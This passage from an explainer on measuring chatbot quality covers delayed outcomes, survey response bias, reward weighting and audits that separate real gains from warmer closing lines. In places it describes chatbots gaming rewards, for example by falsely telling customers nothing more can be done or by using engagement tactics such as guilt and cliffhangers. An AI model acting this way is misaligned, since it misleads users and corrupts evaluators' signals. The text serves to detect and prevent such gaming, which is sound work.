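A chatbot company has no compulsory next course, but it has several substitutes.

| Measure | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up survey | Asking two weeks later whether the refund arrived | Few people answer, and some misremember |
| Observed result | The repaired code still passes its tests, or the customer doesn't reopen the ticket | Someone who has given up doesn't reopen the ticket either |
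| Retention | The user comes back within 30 days | People also come back out of habit, or because the first answer failed |
| Fitted proxy | Early behaviour that predicted the result in the past | A new chatbot can change the behaviour without changing the result |

Observed results are the best of these where they exist, because they don't depend on anyone's opinion or willingness to answer. They suit coding and customer service better than marriage advice. They also need protection from manipulation by the system being evaluated. For example, a chatbot rewarded for tickets that stay closed can increase its reward by wrongly telling customers that nothing more can be done.

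A fitted proxy saves waiting. The company takes old conversations whose results it knows and estimates the average result for each pattern of early signals:

index(s) = E[result | early signals = s]

It then compares two versions of the chatbot by their average index. Suppose, in an invented example, that 80 percent of users who don't rephrase their question within an hour solved their problem, against 40 percent of those who do. With the old chatbot, half of users rephrase, so the index is 60 percent. With the new one, only 30 percent do, so the index rises to 68 percent. If the new chatbot gives better answers, that increase may be accurate. If it only sounds more confident, users stop rephrasing without having solved their problem, and the true figure may still be 60 percent.

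In the calculus results, professors whose students earned higher marks tended to have students who did worse later. The marks would still look like a good proxy in a comparison of individual students, because those with high marks in calculus presumably do well in engineering too. A company therefore has to check its proxy against past experiments in which it compared whole versions of the chatbot and waited for the results.

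### Why people come back

Retention is the easiest long-term measure to collect, but a return visit doesn't show whether the earlier advice helped. Someone who got good tax advice may not return until the next year, while someone who got bad advice may return the next day with the same question. Sharma and colleagues describe users who consulted Claude compulsively, even after saying that they meant to act on their own. A retention metric would count each of those visits as a success. Neither OpenAI's promise to weigh long-term satisfaction more heavily nor the Meta survey question about intending to return resolves this ambiguity.

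Evidence from companion chatbots suggests that some users become dependent on them. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, partly because people spent less time with others. Lonely people may also be more likely to keep using a companion, so this alone doesn't prove harm. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) gives firmer evidence from a trial. People who had given up AI for a time were less lonely than a comparison group, and the difference was still there two weeks after the trial ended.

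Neither result means every return visit is a bad sign. A company can learn more by separating visits about the same unsolved problem from visits about something new, and by asking regular users whether they want to use the chatbot more, less or the same amount. It can also withhold the chatbot from randomly chosen volunteers for a week and measure how they get on.

### When unhappy users answer more often

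Differences in response rates distort follow-up surveys, and the direction can vary between surveys. Satisfied users of Google's recommender answered more often, but two weeks after a failed repair, people with a complaint may be the most likely to reply.

Suppose a company sends a follow-up question after 1,000 conversations and gets 100 answers, 60 from happy users and 40 from unhappy ones, for a score of 60 percent. If unhappy users were twice as likely to answer (16 percent against 8 percent), each unhappy answer represents half as many people as each happy one. The 40 unhappy answers count as 20, and the corrected share of happy users is 60/(60 + 20), or 75 percent.

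| | All users | Answers | Weight | Weighted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 750 | 60 | 12.5 | 750 |
| Unhappy | 250 | 40 | 6.25 | 250 |
| Share happy | 75% | 60% | | 75% |

A larger survey wouldn't shrink the 15-point error. The error could also differ between versions of the chatbot, as in the A/B tests that Yildiz and colleagues simulated, and that difference could look like a real difference in satisfaction.

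The factor of two is hard to find because the answers don't reveal it. If unhappy users were three times as likely to answer, the true share of happy users would be 82 percent. One solution is to randomly pick 90 of the 900 people who didn't answer and pursue them with phone calls or payment until nearly all of them do. With a true factor of two, about 69 of the 90 would be happy, which implies 690 of the 900. Adding the 60 happy people who answered at once gives 750 out of 1,000, with no assumption about who prefers to reply.

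The Character.AI researchers faced a similar problem, since only 439 of their 1,182 participants (37 percent) answered the second survey. They used a Heckman correction, which models who answers again and then adjusts the results for the link between answering and the outcome. This requires assumptions about that link that can't be fully checked against the data. They also kept the 108 people who had stopped using chatbots and recorded their use as zero. A company that surveyed only its current users would have missed these people.

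### Linking a result to a conversation

Weeks after a conversation, its effect is hard to separate from everything else in the user's life. Randomly assigning users to different versions of the chatbot lets the company estimate the average difference between versions, but this requires many users. Detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations requires about 6,300 answers per version, which takes 63,000 conversations if one user in ten responds. The company then learns which version did better, but not which replies caused the difference.

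Developers may also replace the model before the results arrive. But a short wait can miss the effect. In the deactivation trial, differences in people's sense of competence and autonomy appeared only at the follow-up, two weeks after the trial ended.

Privacy limits how far a company can link conversations to later outcomes. Sharma and colleagues never followed a person from one conversation to the next, so they could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same chat. To detect later regret, a company has to keep conversations linked to users for weeks, and the conversations that most need checking are often about health, money or relationships. It could recruit a panel of volunteers, replace their names with random codes and delete the link on a fixed date, though volunteers may differ from other users.

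Even if everyone responded, their answers would depend on memory. Luettgau and colleagues warn that their participants may have misremembered whether they followed the advice, or said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Someone asked to rate a conversation from two weeks ago may recall its best moment and its ending, and later events may affect that memory. Questions about facts, such as whether the refund came or whether the user made the investment, are less open to this distortion than a request for another rating.

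Later ratings also reward luck. In the earlier restaurant example, investing was worth 9 or 1 and the bank was worth 6. If the chance of success is 60 percent instead of 40, investing is worth 5.8 on average, slightly less than the bank. But if each investor compares results with someone who kept the money in the bank, the investor does better six times in ten. A company that trained its chatbot on those comparisons would teach it to recommend the restaurant, even though everyone had waited for the real outcome and reported it honestly. To avoid this, the company would have to record how much each person gained or lost.

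## Combining the signals and checking the trained system

Each signal described so far has its own weakness, so a developer who uses several can check each against the others. The steps below go from deciding what to measure to deciding whether to release, with the airline's chatbot as the example.

### State the measure, then choose the signals

The airline should first define a good conversation in terms that someone outside the team could check. The definition might require that the chatbot settle the passenger's problem correctly within a week, and rank the less tedious of two equally successful conversations higher. Without this definition, the man who got his flight and the woman who got the wrong deadline both count as a 5. Writing it before any ratings arrive also prevents the team from picking whichever measure its new model does well on.

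The costs and delays in this table are rough, and they depend on the product.

| Signal | What it captures | Main distortion | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation rating | The whole conversation as the user remembers it, including faults that build up | Extra weight on the ending and the peak | Low | None |
| Turn rating | How good one reply seemed at the time | Undervalues replies that pay off later, such as clarifying questions | Low for a sample of replies, high if annotators rate them all | None for users, days for annotators |
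| Simulated hindsight | Likely consequences that the user can't see yet | The simulator's errors, and the way its story ends | Moderate, mostly computing | Hours |
| Delayed outcome | What happened to the user | Luck, missing answers and other events in the user's life | High, because it needs follow-up, large samples and stored personal data | Days to months |

The signal closest to the measure is often too slow or scarce to train on. For the airline, that signal is its booking and claims records. The airline could train mainly on turn ratings and simulated hindsight, give conversation ratings a small weight because they catch repetition and contradictions, and reserve the records for checking the trained system.

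At least one signal should stay out of training. Once a signal is part of the reward, a rise in it may show only that training worked as designed. OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT‑4o update had this weakness.

### Write the questions

"How was your chat?" leaves users to choose which moments to think about. The airline could instead ask about named parts of the conversation before asking for an overall score:

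| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| When you explained your problem, how well did the chatbot understand it? | 1 to 5 |
| How useful were the flights or answers it suggested along the way? | 1 to 5 |
| Is your problem solved? | Yes, no, can't tell yet |
| From your first message to your last, how well did the chatbot help you? | 1 to 5 |

The questions could appear below a short recap, such as "You asked to rebook a cancelled flight. You turned down three suggestions and accepted the fourth." Ordinary software should write the recap from the log, because a chatbot that wrote the recap itself could learn to word it favourably.

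The evidence that this wording reduces ending effects is indirect. In *On the Making of an Experience*, Ariely and Zauberman (2000) played annoying sounds to 54 students, who rated the annoyance of each sequence from 0 to 100. Every sequence contained the same amount of noise, but some grew louder towards the end and others softer. Without breaks, the sequences that grew louder scored 81.5 and those that grew softer scored 51.3. Adding short silences between the parts cut the gap by about half, with scores of 74.3 and 58.8. Having students rate their annoyance as they listened cut it by about a third. A second experiment, in which 120 students watched simulated share portfolios rise and fall, gave similar results. In four more experiments, reported in *Differential partitioning of extended experiences*, Ariely and Zauberman (2003) found that dividing an experience into more parts led people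 to weight the parts more equally.

In the 2000 experiments, the experience was divided while it was happening. Ariely and Zauberman suggest that asking someone about their meetings and phone calls, rather than their day, would work the same way, but they didn't test it. The evidence for a recap is also indirect. The Association for Psychological Science's *It’s the Last Bite That Keeps You Coming Back for More* describes a study in which people rated a glass of juice as they drank it. Those who saw their earlier ratings remembered more accurately how much they had enjoyed the first ounce. But the study measured how soon they wanted more juice and didn't measure how they scored the whole glass.

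Asking people to rate parts of an experience can also make their overall score a worse measure. Across ten experiments, Mehr and Simmons (2024), in *How Does Rating Specific Features of an Experience Alter Consumers' Overall Evaluations*, found that people rated a mediocre experience about 0.3 points higher on a 5-star scale when they also rated its features, while ratings of good experiences stayed the same. In a restaurant scenario, the extra questions also weakened the correlation between the overall score and people's intention to go there or recommend it, from 0.67 to 0.56. The most likely explanation is that people who have already marked down the bad service don't want to punish the restaurant twice.

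The case closest to a conversation was a gallery of four paintings. Rating each painting raised the gallery's overall score by only 0.1, which was borderline statistically significant. A box for written comments didn't raise scores.

Moving the overall question may not solve the problem, because it already came first in several of these experiments. QuestionPro, a survey-software company, quotes a 2003 marketing paper that found overall scores are "more extreme and better explained" when they come after ratings of the parts. But people may be making their overall score consistent with their earlier ratings, which would make the scores easier to explain but not more accurate.

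The airline should therefore give half its users all four questions and the other half only the last one, then check which group's overall scores better match the claims records. It can also use the answers about the parts as separate scores and set their weights itself. Users give those answers after they know how things turned out, so the ending can still influence them.

Labels on the rating scale can also draw attention away from the ending. *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (2024) gives a language model such labels, and a 4 means that most turns succeeded or moved the user closer to the goal. The spreadsheet conversation couldn't get a 4, because nine of its twelve replies failed. A developer who cares only about the final result would need different labels.

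Smith and colleagues mention earlier research that tried several phrasings and kept the one that produced the most agreement among raters. That makes ratings less noisy, but raters can also agree because they all overweight the ending.

### Randomise when the questions appear

The airline can extend the timing test described earlier to three random groups, asked for a rating after one reply, at the end of the conversation, or the next day. Comparing the groups is safer than choosing a time from the literature, because published studies have found timing effects in opposite directions.

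Sinclair, Wang and Adcock (2024), in *First impressions or good endings?*, had people open boxes of objects of equal total value. In some boxes, the valuable objects were clustered at the beginning, middle or end. Shortly afterward, people strongly preferred boxes that started well, but after a night's delay they liked all three kinds of cluster equally. Montgomery and Unnava (2009), in *Temporal Sequence Effects*, attribute the usual preference for improving sequences to memory, and argue that a delay can reverse it as the final moments become harder to recall.

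Sinclair and colleagues also found that people who judged a box soon after opening it kept preferring early rewards. Asking users for a rating immediately may therefore keep their opinion from changing later, so no user should be in both the immediate and the next-day group.

### Set the weights and train

A weight is easier to judge as a rate of exchange between success and pleasantness. Suppose the reward is

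reward = a · (1 if the problem is solved, otherwise 0) + b · rating

In the invented experiment described earlier, which varied the result and the goodbye independently, solving the problem raised the rating by 1.3 points on average and a warm close raised it by 0.6. If a and b are both 1, solving the problem adds 2.3 to the reward and a warm close adds 0.6, as much as a 26-point rise in the percentage of problems solved. If a is 4 and b is still 1, the warm close adds as much as an 11-point rise. Reducing that to 2 points would require a to be about 29 times as large as b, and the ratings would then contribute almost nothing else.

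A better approach is to remove the influence of a conversation's closing lines from the reward model. The team can copy each rated conversation, change only those lines, and give both versions the same label, so that the reward model learns to ignore the difference. To make the edits, the team could adapt a prompt from *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) that has a language model improve one named attribute of a reply, preserve everything else, and then check that it has done so.

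Before using the reward model, the team should test it on new pairs of replies. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) defines two measures for pairs that differ mainly in one feature. The skew rate is how often the model prefers the reply with more of the feature, and the miscalibration rate is how far the model's preferences depart from those of a human majority. If the model prefers the warmer close in 80 of 100 pairs and a human majority prefers it in only 55, the model exaggerates the human preference for warmth. But human preferences about closes may be biased too, so a team that measures success should aim for a skew rate near 50 percent.

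The team should also train one copy of the chatbot without the conversation ratings. Any difference between the two copies shows what the ratings contributed.

### Two audits of the trained model

In the first audit, the team runs the old and new models on the same tasks and cuts everything after the last sentence with information about the task. This removes compliments, good wishes and general offers of help but keeps, for example, a reminder about a deadline. A fixed plain sentence can replace the cut text so that the conversation doesn't seem to end abruptly. Raters then score either the full or the cut version without knowing which model wrote it.

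For example, ratings of full conversations might rise from 4.10 to 4.40, while ratings of conversations with the close removed rise only from 4.10 to 4.15. About five-sixths of the 0.30 gain would then lie in the close. Such an estimate needs a lot of ratings. With a standard deviation of 1 and 500 ratings for each of the four versions, the remaining gain would be 0.05 give or take 0.12, so the share of the improvement that survives the cut could be anything from none to more than half.

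The second audit swaps the closes. The team puts the new model's closing lines on the old model's conversations and the reverse, which might give these illustrative ratings:

| | Old close | New close |
|---|---|---|
| Old conversation | 4.10 | 4.35 |
| New conversation | 4.15 | 4.40 |

The new close adds 0.25 whichever model wrote the rest of the conversation, and the new conversation adds 0.05 whichever close follows it. Every version has a real ending, so the result can't come from raters disliking conversations that stop abruptly. If the new close had helped only the new conversations, that would probably be because it suits them, perhaps by referring to what the chatbot has just done.

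A closing message that mentions a particular flight can't be moved to another conversation unchanged. A language model can rewrite it, but will also alter other things. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that GPT‑4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever the instruction. Comparing an original with its rewrite therefore also measures the effect of those corrections.

Their solution is to rewrite twice. For a conversation y with a plain close, the effect of warmth on the score is

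δ = score(warm rewrite of y) − score(plain rewrite of that warm rewrite)

Both versions have been through the rewriter, so its side effects cancel out on average if they have an additive effect on the score and don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Reber and colleagues tested the method on reward models, but human raters may notice signs of rewriting that don't affect a reward model's score.

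Both audits rely on people reading other people's conversations. Smith and colleagues note that trained experts agree more and detect differences better than crowdworkers, but are harder to recruit. The audits also do not measure what a model does before its closing lines, such as when it mentions a problem.

### Warning signs

The team can look for such changes by running both models on the same set of tasks and comparing the transcripts.

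| Change in the new model | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Longer closes | The answers have more steps, and a summary helps | See whether the extra length remains when the answers have equally many steps |
| Warmer closes | More users arrive upset, or write warmly themselves | Compare replies to identical user messages |
| Bad news comes earlier | The user has more time to act on it | See whether the chatbot also states it as clearly as before |
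| Bad news disappears | There is less of it, because a booking tool now fails less often | Compare what the chatbot said with the tool's log |
| More offers to continue | The tasks have a natural next step | Read a sample and see whether each offer names something the user needs |

A language model can do the counting with a prompt from *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) that finds uncalled-for ways of prolonging a conversation or encouraging return visits. The prompt lists cliffhangers, unfinished threads, guilt, promises to be always available and invitations to return without a concrete reason. It also lists "Try it and let me know!", which is sensible for a coding assistant to write after suggesting a fix. People should therefore read a sample of what the prompt flags before the team treats a higher count as a problem.

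### Decide whether to release

The team should set its conditions for release before seeing the audits, and name someone who can block the release if the model doesn't meet those conditions. The airline might require that the share of correct bookings and claims doesn't fall, that the rating gain with closes removed exceeds the margin of error, and that somebody has explained every warning sign.

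The illustrative model would fail the second condition. Its warmer close might be harmless, but the ratings are no reason to release the model. If the airline's records show that the model also solves more problems, the airline could change the conditions for its next model, but it shouldn't waive them for this one. If warmth raises ratings mostly in conversations that failed, it would be better to retrain the model with the close's influence removed.

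Many teams don't need all of this. A plain conversation rating is good enough when the company writes the closing message itself, uses the same one for every version, and gets similar response rates for each. It also works when users can see at once whether they succeeded, as with a password reset, or when the company wants to know how fondly people remember a game. A team that uses ratings only to spot a sudden drop in quality can also rely on them, because it isn't training a system to raise them.

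For anything else, the team can check its past releases. If the conversation rating and the held-back signal favored the same version in nearly all of them, the team can use the rating for routine comparisons. It should repeat the check whenever it starts training on the rating or increases its weight, since the past agreement came from models whose training rewarded them less for steering how conversations end.
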